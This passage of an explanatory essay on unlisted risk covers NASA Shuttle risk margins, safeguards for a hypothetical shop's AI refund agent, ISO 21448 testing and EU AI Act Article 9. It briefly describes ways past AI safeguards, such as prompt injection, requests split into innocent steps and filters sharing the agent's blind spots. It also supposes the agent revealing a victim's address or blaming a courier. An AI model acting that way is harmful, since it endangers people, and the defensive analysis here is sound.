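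| Capture–recapture | The number of hazards that similar teams could find but missed | Hazards that such teams can't find, and how serious any of the missing ones are |
| Forecasts from near misses | How often a known behaviour will occur at a larger scale | Behaviours nobody has named |

Only failure-free testing puts a true upper limit on unidentified risk, and it limits only how often failures happen. To limit the total loss, the shop also needs a limit on the loss from each failure. The payment system sets one by rejecting any refund larger than the order price. If the shop's most expensive product costs $2,000, then 300 wrongful payments in a million requests can't cost more than $600,000. The managers can rely on that figure, with 95% confidence, for every cause that had a fair chance to show up in the tests, including causes they haven't thought of.

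For harms with no such ceiling, the frequency has to be extremely low, and the amount of testing needed soon becomes impossible. Engineers facing this problem have sometimes added a margin based on how much the risk assessments of past programmes underestimated the risk.

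## How far did assessed risk fall short of actual risk on the Space Shuttle?

The best record of such an underestimate comes from the Space Shuttle. NASA flew its shuttles 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two with their crews, Challenger in 1986, on the 25th flight, and Columbia in 2003. Engineers estimated the risk many times during the program, and near the end NASA recalculated the risk of the earliest flights.

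### What people believed at the time

Before the Challenger accident, managers thought the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. These figures come from a Florida Today report relayed by Pearlman (2011) in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one. A NASA director quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* gave the agency's earlier estimate as 1 in 10,000, a hundred times lower than the engineers' figure.

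The table includes the formal estimates that Benjamin and colleagues list, along with a contractor's study from just after the Challenger accident, which the Los Angeles Times reported.

| Date | Basis of the estimate | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | A contractor's engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | A similar approach with more use of failure data | About 1 in 35 |
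| After Challenger | A contractor's study for NASA | 1 in 78 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house probabilistic assessment, limited to some systems and flight phases | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | A similar analysis, unpublished | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full probabilistic assessments | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

The estimates didn't improve steadily. The risk estimated in 1998 was almost seven times lower than the risk estimated in 1983, even though Challenger had been lost in between.

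### Recalculating the early risk

NASA's later figures came from probabilistic risk assessment, the method that nuclear analysts use. The shuttle's analysts relied partly on fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues describe the model in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*. Almost 200 engineers, astronauts and others had contributed to it. It covered a typical mission from liftoff until the shuttle stopped on the runway, but left out spacewalks, hazards from the cargo and most work on the ground.

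The model's 2009 version put the chance of losing the shuttle and crew at 1 in 85 per flight, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. By then NASA had lost two shuttles in 129 flights, or about 1 in 65, which Hamlin and colleagues considered close to the model's estimate.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Two losses in 129 flights are compatible with an average risk anywhere from about 1 in 18 to 1 in 530. The analysts also knew about both accidents when they built the model. The 1 in 85 estimate was for the shuttle of 2009, after NASA had reduced foam loss and added inspection, repair and rescue in orbit. The flight record, however, includes the earlier, more dangerous versions. The model's previous version, which lacked most of those improvements, gave 1 in 67.

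In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used the late model and 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at important points in the programme, starting with the first flight. Pearlman reports the resulting chance of disaster as 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, which ended with Challenger's last, and 1 in 90 by 2011. Benjamin and colleagues include a chart that gives the same analysis's figure for the first flight as 1 in 12. By either figure, the risk on the first flight was roughly ten times what the engineers had thought and about ten thousand times what the managers had.

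At the recalculated risk, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss. It did complete them, and the successes made people overconfident. By the 3/n rule for failure-free tests, 24 flights without a loss rule out only a risk above about 1 in 8 per flight.

Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk fell in steps, although engineers often assume that risk falls smoothly as they learn from each flight. Risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because NASA hadn't dealt with the main causes. Benjamin and colleagues report that it dropped by about 40% after the redesign that followed Challenger and about 35% after the changes that followed Columbia.

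John Shannon, the shuttle programme's manager in 2011, was only partly right when he said of the early risk that "there was no way to know at the time". NASA couldn't have established that the risk was 1 in 9, but the 1983 estimate of 1 in 35 was within a factor of four of that figure and gave good reason to doubt 1 in 100,000.

### The hazards were known, but the estimates were too low

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On Challenger's last flight, hot gas got past an O-ring and struck the external fuel tank, which ruptured. On Columbia's last flight, a piece of insulating foam broke off the tank during launch and made a hole in the front edge of a wing, which let in hot gas when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere.

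Before either accident, engineers knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the spacecraft. Benjamin and colleagues therefore class both risks as underappreciated, not unknown. They blame overconfidence from past successes and poor checking of models, such as the model of foam damage, which nobody had adequately tested across the full range of flight conditions.

Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019) point out in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* that the same kinds of O-ring and foam anomalies had occurred on earlier shuttle flights. The official investigations found that NASA's procedures had failed to reveal how dangerous those anomalies were.

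In the terms used for the shop's register, most of the risk missing from the shuttle's assessments was E, the error in the estimates for listed risks, and little was N, the risk that nobody had listed. Benjamin and colleagues think N was small because much of the technology was mature and NASA had tested the new parts extensively before the first crewed flight. The shuttle is therefore strong evidence that assessments can be far too low. It is weak evidence about how much risk comes from unidentified hazards, because N could be much larger in a system with less familiar technology.

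To measure the gap, Benjamin and colleagues estimated what a detailed assessment would have found if the accidents hadn't yet happened. They took the recalculated risk for the first flight, 1 in 12, and replaced the figures for debris strikes and booster failure with the much lower ones from the late model, which reduced the total to 1 in 42. By the same method, the actual risk was about five times the known risk just before the 25th flight, and about three times just before the 87th.

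The factor of five is the ratio of the actual risk to the estimate from a thorough assessment, which nobody had carried out at the time. The managers' estimate was much further off.

### Turning the record into a margin

Benjamin and colleagues collected similar ratios for other systems. A ratio of 1 means that the known risks accounted for all the risk.

| System | Total risk divided by known risk | Source of the ratio |
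|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, before the 25th flight | 5 | Recalculated risk, with and without the lessons of the accidents |
| Shuttle, before the 87th flight | 3 | Same |
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | 10 | Early failures compared with the later record |
| Atlas rocket | 3 | Same |
| Delta rocket | 1 | Same |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 | Core melts compared with the 1975 prediction |
| Hydro-mechanical devices | 6 | Fall in failures as the devices matured |
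| US Army systems | 3 | Same |

Some of these figures are rough. The nuclear figure reaches 10 only if the count stops after the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included two of the three core melts. The hydro-mechanical devices at first failed up to 12 times as often as mature ones, and the Army systems up to six times as often. Benjamin and colleagues halved both numbers because they assumed that better technology explained a factor of two.

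They used these records to draw up guidelines for a margin, expressed as a multiple of the known risk. With a margin of 4, the unknown and underappreciated risks together are four times the known risk, so the total risk is five times the known risk.

| Margin | When it applies | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same or an equivalent system has flown at least 125 times and its risk has levelled off | Four launch systems after 125 flights |
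| About 1 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, open management, no significantly new technology | Delta |
| About 2 | New technology with moderate time pressure, or with more pressure but safety still first | Atlas, and the shuttle as if it had the post-Columbia improvements from the start |
| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, hierarchical management | Shuttle |
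| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, technology well beyond past experience | Molniya and Soyuz |

The margin is also larger for systems with tightly connected subsystems, because a fault in one subsystem can spread to another in ways the designers didn't expect. For the safest kind of new system, the guideline is more cautious than the data justify. It gives Delta a margin of about 1, although Delta had almost no excess risk.

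Suppose NASA sets a hypothetical safety threshold of a 1 in 50 chance, from all causes, of losing the crew on a new spacecraft's first flight. The assessment finds a known risk of 1 in 100, which alone would meet the threshold. But the spacecraft uses new technology and its developers are under heavy pressure, so a margin of 4 times the known risk is added. The estimated total is then 5 in 100, or 1 in 20, and the spacecraft fails. To pass with the same margin, it would need a known risk no higher than 1 in 250.

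Spacecraft developers keep reserves for cost, schedule and mass. Benjamin and colleagues note that safety policies hadn't required a similar margin for calculated probabilities of loss, and argue that omitting one amounts to assuming that unknown and underappreciated risks are small.

Benjamin and colleagues estimate total risk as a multiple of known risk because fixing a known risk often reduces unknown ones too. After Columbia, NASA began inspecting shuttles in orbit for foam damage, and the inspections could also find damage from tiny meteoroids. But Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow fix doesn't reduce other risks. This is a serious weakness if developers work to pass the threshold. If the known risk is 1 in 100 and the other risks total 4 in 100, developers might use narrow fixes to reduce the known risk to 1 in 500. Multiplying that by five would give a total of 1 in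 100, which passes. The other risks would still be 4 in 100, so the real total would be about 1 in 24, twice what NASA would tolerate.

### Entering unknown causes in the model

Everett and Dezfuli include the missing risk in the assessment by adding an entry for unknown causes, which can go into the fault tree for the whole system and for individual subsystems.

To give the entry a probability, they start with a belief about the total. For example, the failure rate of launch vehicles has historically levelled off at around 1 in 200, so an engineer has little reason to believe that a new one will do better than 1 in 500. Rearranging their formula for the total gives the unknown part:

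P(unknown) = (P(total) − P(known)) / (1 − P(known))

If the known causes have a 10% chance of destroying the system and experts believe the total is 30%, the unknown causes have a chance of 0.2/0.9, or about 22%.

Unlike a fixed multiple, the estimate can change with experience. Each successful flight makes a large unknown risk less likely but hardly changes a conventional assessment. The entries can also show which subsystems to search more closely.

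However, the answer depends heavily on the experts' belief. If they thought the total was 15%, the unknown part would be under 6%. Youngblood and Dezfuli doubt that anyone can justify a single precise starting belief when data are sparse. An alternative is to try a set of reasonable beliefs. If they all lead to the same decision, the disagreement doesn't matter; otherwise, the decision-maker learns that the evidence isn't enough to settle the question.

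Specialists also disagree about what a conventional assessment measures. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that new rockets fail more often than predicted because the models typically describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flights have exposed many of its early faults. They instead estimate early risk from the flight records of past rockets. Youngblood and Dezfuli call the idea that an assessment describes the mature system "a hope, rather than an insight", because fixing one fault can introduce another and some unknown risks may never go away. NASA's change to the way it applied foam to the shuttle supports their view, because it made a mature vehicle more dangerous.

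Youngblood and Dezfuli also describe an incentive that makes assessments incomplete. Analysts with limited time tend to stop modelling once the calculated risk looks low enough to convince reviewers, so they are least likely to look for missing risks when the result is favourable.

Their main advice is to learn from anomalies quickly. Before the first flight, engineers should write down the range of behaviour they consider normal. Whenever the system goes outside that range, even harmlessly, they should reopen the safety case and either prevent the anomaly from recurring or limit its effects. Under this rule, a damaged O-ring on a successful flight would have counted as evidence against the shuttle's safety. The rule can't help with a fault that causes a disaster the first time it appears.

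### What NASA advises now

NASA's current guidance is the *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024). It is the first update since the 2011 version, according to NASA's *Updated Handbook Takes a Comprehensive and Integrated Approach to Risk Management* (2025). The handbook warns that a risk estimate based only on identified scenarios is "systematically non-conservative", meaning it tends to be too low. It advises managers to add an allowance for unknown and underappreciated risk before comparing the estimate with the risk they are willing to tolerate. For a very complex and novel mission with a calculated 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew, it suggests that the total could be 5 in 100.

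The handbook extends the idea beyond safety. In one example, a project has a budget limit of $300 million, and its managers will tolerate a 10% chance of exceeding it. They expect three significant cost risks, and unknown risks half as large as the known ones. The limit for each known risk is then:

10% / (1.5 × 3) = 2.2%

Without the allowance, the limit would be 3.3%. The allowance is a practical way to use the estimate because it makes the team hold its known risks to a stricter limit, which leaves room for unidentified ones.

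Dezfuli and colleagues recommend using "leading indicators" to choose the size of the allowance. These are conditions that have accompanied past losses, such as complexity, novelty, schedule pressure and poor management. The handbook reproduces data on robotic spacecraft showing that failed and impaired projects tended to have too little money for their complexity. A manager can use such a pattern without knowing what will go wrong. NASA projects don't have to follow this guidance.

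### How far to trust the margin

The guidelines are based on very few programmes. Delta differed from Atlas in its time pressure and its use of proven parts, and the shuttle differed from both in many ways, so the data can't show how much each factor contributed. Benjamin and colleagues say that the margins aren't meant as fixed rules and that most of their data come from spaceflight.

Hindsight affects the shuttle figures in both directions. They may be too high, because analysts who have seen two accidents will naturally give those accidents a high probability. The recalculated risks imply about 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, and 3.8 in total even if all 110 later flights had been as safe as the last ones. The actual total was two. If 3.8 losses were expected, the chance of two or fewer would be roughly one in four, so the figures are plausible, but the programme may also have been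 safer than they suggest.

These estimates may also be too low, because the late model probably leaves out any dangerous fault that never appeared in 135 flights. The "actual risk" described by Benjamin and colleagues is a total of only the risks identified by the end of the programme.

The margins are even harder to apply to AI systems. Benjamin and colleagues intend them only for a known risk that has been fully assessed and is consistent with experience of similar systems. AI developers have no comparable record of long-running systems whose disasters have been counted. A list of hazards rated "low" or "medium" contains no probability to multiply, and an incomplete list would understate the known risk before any margin was applied. A developer that replaces its model every few months also can't easily build up the experience that would justify a margin of zero.

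Deliberate misuse is also difficult to assess because, as Dezfuli and colleagues note, the likelihood of a hostile act can change quickly with circumstances. They therefore prefer to assume that a credible attack will happen and ask how well the defences would hold. A ratio from rocket failures does not measure the strength of those defences.

Many of the conditions that raise the margin apply to AI, including new technology, competition to release quickly and systems that go beyond their designers' experience. These conditions are a reason to expect that a developer's risk estimate is too low, but they don't show whether it should be multiplied by two, ten or a hundred. Adding no margin is the same as multiplying by one, and among the new launch systems in this record, only Delta, which was built from parts that had already flown, comes close to justifying that.

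## Which measures reduce harm from risks nobody has listed?

Adding a margin such as NASA's makes a risk estimate more realistic but does not make the system safer. Controls such as the shop's filter against prompt injection do make a system safer, but each targets a risk somebody has already identified.

Other measures work without anyone predicting the cause. A fire door holds back a fire whether it starts in the kitchen or in faulty wiring. Such measures rely on something that many causes have in common. Every wrongful refund has to pass through the shop's payment system, so a restriction there can stop frauds that nobody has imagined. Bengio and colleagues say that general methods such as staged release and monitoring can mitigate "some unexpected risks" from AI, though they don't estimate how much.

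Two unlisted risks lead the shop to pay wrongful refunds. Account thefts cost $100,000 a year, and refunds for parcels the warehouse has already replaced cost $150,000. Suppose each theft takes $500 and each double payment costs $50. Then 200 of the shop's 100,000 refunds a year are thefts and 3,000 are double payments. The managers don't know these figures, so they couldn't do the following calculations.

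### Searching harder

The most direct measure is to look for more risks, preferably with different people. The shop's staff based their risk register on what they knew about refunds. A warehouse manager would know that lost parcels are replaced automatically, and a bank's fraud investigator would ask what a thief could do with a stolen password.

Hazard-analysis methods help people find risks that don't come to mind in a workshop. Bengio and colleagues list one such method for AI, systems-theoretic process analysis, which starts from the actions by which one part of a system controls another. For each action, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. Paying a refund is one of the agent's actions, and asking when that would be wrong can lead the staff to the customer who already has a replacement, even if nobody had that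 case in mind. But analysts who leave the warehouse out of their diagram would probably still miss that case.

In red teaming, people pose as attackers and try to make the system fail. They can adapt their attacks to the system, which a standard test can't do. Bengio and colleagues warn that the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions it has, and how many rounds of attack it attempts. Finding nothing doesn't show that the risk is low, because a team with little access or time often misses flaws.

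Suppose the warehouse manager joins a second workshop and spots the double payments, and a new check stops nine in ten of them, cutting their cost to $15,000 a year. The thefts still cost $100,000, because nobody at the workshop thought of them. The register's total rises from $150,000 to $165,000 because the double payments now have a row, although the actual risk has fallen by $135,000. Managers who judge their staff by the register's total would therefore discourage them from looking for unlisted risks.

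### Limiting exposure

The shop could give the agent only a tenth of all refunds for the first three months. If losses are proportional to the number of refunds, the two unlisted risks cost $6,250 over those months instead of $62,500. But if nobody discovers them during the trial, losses then rise to the full rate and total $193,750 for the first year. A staged release is therefore most useful when somebody looks for problems during the trial.

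A company can also give a system only the powers it needs for its task, which security engineers call "least privilege". The shop's agent can send money to any card a customer names, but it rarely needs to. The payment system could allow refunds only to the card that paid for the order, which would stop most thieves who take over an account and enter their own card. If this stops nine thefts in ten, the remaining thefts cost $10,000 a year. The shop could adopt the rule without thinking of thieves, because the agent rarely needs to pay any other card. The rule doesn't prevent double payments, because those go to the right card.

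A cap on use limits sudden losses. If the agent can't pay out more than $8,000 a day, criminals who find a flaw and share it online can't take more than $16,000 in two days. But the two unlisted risks together cost only about $685 a day, so they could continue for years without reaching the cap.

### Limiting consequences

An engineer who builds a bridge to carry twice its expected load doesn't need to know whether the extra weight will come from lorries or snow. Unlike NASA's numerical margin, this design margin makes the structure stronger. But it protects only against extra weight, so it may not help when a ship hits a pier.

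For software, making actions reversible is often more useful. The shop could hold each refund for three days and email the customer immediately. If half of the theft victims read the email and object in time, the thefts would cost $50,000 a year. The delay doesn't reduce losses from double payments, because a customer about to receive both a replacement and a refund has little reason to complain. It also annoys honest customers, who already dislike waiting for human review.

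Shutting down an AI system works against almost any cause of harm, provided that somebody notices a problem and has the authority to act. NIST's framework, in MANAGE 2.4 (reproduced by Barrett and colleagues), calls for mechanisms and clear responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose behaviour is inconsistent with their intended use. The organisation also needs another way to do the system's work. If the shop has dismissed the employees who used to handle refunds, switching off the agent also stops legitimate refunds, so managers will hesitate to do it.

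### Finding out sooner

The total loss from a steady unlisted risk is the monthly loss multiplied by the number of months until somebody notices and fixes it. Monitoring can shorten that time, but it often covers only expected harms. The shop's indicator counts false claims about missing parcels, and it could stay at its normal level for years while thieves emptied accounts.

For a broader check based on outcomes, an employee could pick 100 refunds at random each month and find out whether the shop owed the money and whether the right person received it. Double payments are 3% of refunds, so one month's sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Thefts are 0.2%, so finding one takes five months on average. If the shop discovers the double payments in the first month and the thefts in the fifth, and takes another month to fix each problem, the double payments cost $25,000 and the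 thefts $50,000.

Even this check would miss the courier who loses work because the agent blamed him, since the employee asks only about money. NIST's *Manage*, a page of suggested actions that accompanies its framework, recommends collecting feedback from "potentially impacted groups" as well as users while a system is in use. An address for couriers' complaints would cost little and might reveal a harm the shop had never decided to measure.

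ISO 14971 requires manufacturers of medical devices to actively collect and review information about a device during production and after sale, including information from its users. They must check whether it reveals a hazard they hadn't recognised, or shows that a risk they accepted is no longer acceptable. If it does, they reassess the risk and consider what to do about devices already in use. This works only if the information reaches the manufacturer, and a nurse who blames herself for a device's error may never report it.

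In MANAGE 2.3, NIST asks for procedures to "respond to and recover from" a previously unknown risk. These procedures begin only once somebody has identified the risk. Barrett and colleagues connect them with work that starts earlier, such as red teaming, independent audits and staged release. This reading is sensible because a recovery procedure is of little use if the risk is discovered too late.

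The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies that draws on NIST's framework, puts containment before eradication and recovery. This order matters when the cause is unknown. If the shop's monthly check finds payments that nobody can explain, the managers should suspend the agent's power to pay before investigating. Otherwise, the thefts would continue while the staff looked for an explanation.

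### The shop's first year

The table shows the first-year cost of the two unlisted risks under each measure, using the same assumptions. It leaves out the cost of the measures.

| Measure | Account thefts | Double payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Second workshop with the warehouse manager | $100,000 | $15,000 | $115,000 |
| Three-month trial with a tenth of refunds | $77,500 | $116,250 | $193,750 |
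| Refunds only to the original card | $10,000 | $150,000 | $160,000 |
| Three-day delay with an email | $50,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| Monthly check of 100 random refunds | $50,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| Trial and monthly check together | $27,500 | $2,500 | $30,000 |

The trial and the monthly check work well together. When the agent handles a tenth of the traffic, the shop loses money at a tenth of the rate, but checking a random sample of 100 refunds reveals a problem about as quickly because the share of bad refunds is the same.

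In other combinations, one measure can make another less effective. With both the card rule and the delay in place, successful thefts fall to about ten a year, worth $5,000. But the monthly check would then take more than eight years on average to find one, so the staff might never learn that thieves were breaking into accounts. They could avoid this by also counting the refunds that the card rule blocks, since about 180 a year would be good evidence of a risk that isn't in the register.

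### Unknown hazards on the road

ISO 21448, a standard for automated cars released in June 2022, explicitly deals with unknown hazards. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns cars that work exactly as specified but are still dangerous because the specification or the technology is inadequate for some situation. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ice on the roof of a truck. The car behind can't detect the ice well, so it doesn't leave extra distance, and then the ice slides off.

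The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The carmaker evaluates the known hazardous scenarios directly and changes the design if the risk is too high. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the goal is to minimise the set of unknown hazardous scenarios.

The set of unknown hazardous scenarios shrinks when testers discover one. It can also shrink when the maker improves the design for another reason. For example, a car that leaves more distance behind every truck in case ice falls off is also safer if the truck drops something no engineer considered.

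A smaller set doesn't necessarily mean much less risk. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) repeats the standard's caution that the size of each set represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. Discovering 100 scenarios that each occur once in 1,000 years may reduce risk less than discovering one that occurs every winter.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in the standard's process. The standard recommends looking for unknown scenarios by exploring real roads and testing fleets of cars over long periods. Monitoring continues after release, partly to check the maker's estimate of residual risk. Problems that emerge in use then feed back into the process (*STEAM & MoSAFE*, 2023).

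#### How far a test car has to drive

The maker needs an acceptance criterion (how much risk is acceptable) and a validation target (how much testing will show that the car meets the criterion). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the usual principle, which is that residual risk should be no greater than that of a competent human driver.

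Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking, which can itself cause a rear-end collision if the car brakes for no reason. The criterion is that unintended braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Traffic statistics supply the human rate. If no unintended braking occurs during the test, the required distance is

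distance = −ln(α) / accepted rate

where α limits the chance that a car that doesn't meet the criterion will pass by luck. Suppose human drivers have one rear-end collision per million kilometres and α is 5%. Then −ln(α) is about 3, and the cars must drive three million kilometres without braking for no reason. This is the 3/n rule again, with kilometres in place of refund requests. A single unintended braking fails the test. The maker can't simply extend the drive afterwards, because that would give an unsafe car extra chances to pass.

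As with the shop's tests, the target also covers scenarios nobody has listed, provided the test routes give them a fair chance to occur.

The maker can shorten the drive by taking into account that most unintended braking does no harm. Suppose another car is close behind half the time, its driver fails to stop in one in five of those cases, and half of the resulting collisions injure somebody. Then 5% of unintended braking causes an injury. If the accepted rate is one injury per million kilometres, the car may brake unintentionally 20 times as often, and the required distance falls to 150,000 kilometres.

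#### Criticism of the targets

Putze and colleagues object that the standard's example treats such percentages as known facts about traffic, although they partly depend on the car. A car that mostly uses motorways will follow trucks more often than one that avoids them. The example also covers only one hazardous behaviour at a time. If braking and swerving can both cause the same injury, and each is given the full allowance for that injury, a car can pass both tests and cause twice the accepted harm.

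Their other complaints are about the text of ISO 21448. It doesn't define "hazardous behaviour", although other central definitions depend on the term. It has few firm requirements, and its clauses on evaluating hazards and planning tests allow a maker to assess every risk without numbers. This matters because German approval rules accept compliance with the standard as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

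Putze and colleagues correct the calculation by adding up the probability of harm over every combination of trigger, behaviour and hazardous event. However, they assume that harm arises only from combinations somebody has identified. Their formula is better for known risks but omits unknown ones, so tests on real roads are still necessary.

The amount of test driving needed is a more practical problem. If the accepted rate is one fatal crash per 500 million kilometres, the formula requires 1.5 billion kilometres. Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways to reduce this distance, including simulation and the use of earlier evidence. They found substantial shortcomings or missing pieces in all ten, though they call their ratings subjective, and concluded that none could fully replace road tests.

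They also quote a draft standard for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions. It suggests about as much road testing for these cars as for cars whose drivers must supervise throughout, although the formula would require more than is feasible. The suggested amount seems chosen more to limit cost than to demonstrate safety.

### When one cause defeats every layer

Testing redundant parts separately can reduce the amount of test driving needed. Suppose a car has two independent systems for detecting obstacles and needs only one to work. If each misses one obstacle in 1,000, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. Testers could test each system with a few thousand obstacles instead of testing the pair with millions. Betschinske and colleagues warn that this method is valid only if the systems have no shared failure modes, or if the calculation accounts for them.

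Layered safeguards, also called defence in depth, rely on the same reasoning. Bengio and colleagues compare them with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which are each imperfect but together reduce infections substantially. An AI developer may train a model to refuse harmful requests and also filter incoming messages and the model's answers. Other layers lie outside the AI system, such as controls on materials for biological weapons. These controls can help against unlisted risks because they work regardless of how an attacker got the model's help.

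Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit of combining safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail at once in one case out of ten billion. If they always fail under the same conditions, all ten will fail 10% of the time, which is ten times as often as a single safeguard with a 1% failure rate.

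Most real systems are probably somewhere in between. If there is a 1% chance of an event that defeats every layer at once, the total risk is at least 1%, however many layers of the same kind the developer adds. An unidentified cause could easily produce such an event, because the same people chose all the layers with the same attacks in mind.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven general ways the techniques might fail, and tentatively concluded that many failures are shared between techniques. For example, a company that is unwilling to pay for safety may weaken several techniques together. Their analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often shared failures occur, but it supports their advice that a less reliable technique can be the better addition if it fails under different conditions from the techniques already in use.

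In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using various models and three programming languages. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, whereas about 115 such failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification that all the agents had received.

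Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues took every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide each answer. Over the million inputs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and more than two-thirds of the groups had none. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average group would have failed less than once, so a safety calculation that assumed independence would have underestimated the average number of failures by a factor of more than 100.

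Using one model for several jobs makes shared failures more likely. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model's blind spots in writing software also affect how it defends and tests that software. It also cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If the shop's prompt-injection filter runs on the same model as its agent, a message that deceives one may also deceive the other.

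*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore recommends layers that rely on partly independent observations, models and authority. The shop's card rule fits this description because the payment system compares two card numbers and never processes the customer's message, so the wording of the message can't lead to an exception.

Bengio and colleagues find that combining safeguards can offer much stronger protection than using one alone, but they also report serious limits. Attackers can split a harmful request into steps that each look innocent. Developers' own figures for models released between May 2024 and August 2025 show that prompt injection succeeded less often over time, but still relatively often when attackers had ten attempts. Human reviewers tend to trust AI systems too much. Combined safeguards also do less to address the effects of widespread use, such as job losses, which can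 happen even if every system works as intended.

Layered safeguards are a good way to reduce unlisted risk, but multiplying their separate failure rates isn't a reliable way to estimate how much they reduce it. Developers need to test the layers together, with attackers who are free to look for one method that gets past them all.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Monitoring and shutdown limit losses that grow over time, but they come too late for harm that is done before anyone notices it. If the agent tells a violent man where his former partner lives, she is still in danger even if the shop switches the agent off a minute later.

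How a developer releases a model also affects what the developer can undo. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it once people have copies. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer also can't make those people install a fix. A staged release to progressively larger groups can reveal problems, but it has to happen before the files become public.

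Developers can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective as defences added after training at preventing people from retraining the model for harmful purposes. But someone has to decide beforehand which material is dangerous, so this mainly reduces risks that the developer has already identified.

Restricting access beforehand requires less foresight. The agent can refund a card without knowing where the customer lives, so the shop can deny it access to home addresses without predicting who might ask for them.

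## What does EU law require of residual risk?

EU law lets companies choose among measures like these, but for some AI systems the remaining risk must be acceptable. This rule is in Article 9 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, education, law enforcement and medical devices, and it binds their providers, the organisations that develop a system or sell it under their own name.

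The shop's refund agent isn't high-risk, because the Act's list doesn't include refunds. But suppose the shop also buys an AI system that reads job applications and ranks candidates for its warehouse. Recruitment is on the list, so the system's developer will have to comply with Article 9.

### Which risks does a provider have to find?

Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 9*, as amended up to 27 July 2026, sets out a continuous process. The provider identifies "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" that the system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights in its intended use. It estimates and evaluates the risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It also evaluates other risks found after sale, and adopts measures against the identified risks.

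The Act defines risk as Guide 51 does, so a provider can't reduce it by buying insurance.

The Act doesn't define "known" or "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and neither did the Commission's proposal. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) credits the legal scholar Schuett with sensible working definitions. On his reading, a known risk is one that has already caused harm or certainly will. It counts as known if the provider could have learned of it with reasonable effort, for example from a public database of AI incidents. A foreseeable risk hasn't caused harm yet, but somebody could already identify it. The worse the possible harm, the more effort the provider has to put into looking for risks, so a provider would find it extremely hard to show that a catastrophe was unforeseeable.

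Suppose the recruitment system loses part of the work history in CVs formatted for screen readers, so it ranks blind applicants too low, and its developer hasn't noticed. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes extracting information from CVs as difficult because their layouts vary so much. The developer could have expected trouble with unusual layouts and tested for it. The risk is unidentified in ISO's sense, but it was probably reasonably foreseeable, so the developer has failed to do what Article 9 requires.

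A provider may also lack the information it needs. Many companies build their systems on another developer's general-purpose model. Punzi and colleagues point out that the company selling the finished recruitment system is responsible for its compliance, even if the model's developer keeps the technical details secret. The developer may therefore know about a weakness that is missing from the provider's list.

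Once blind applicants have complained, the fault looks obvious, and a court judging whether it was foreseeable may overestimate how easy it was to predict. A provider can protect itself by keeping dated records of where it looked for risks, whom it asked and why it stopped. Those records would also help a court to recognise a provider that hardly looked.

Paragraph 3 further limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by giving adequate technical information. If AI recruitment puts many human recruiters out of work, for example, the developer can do little about that through design.

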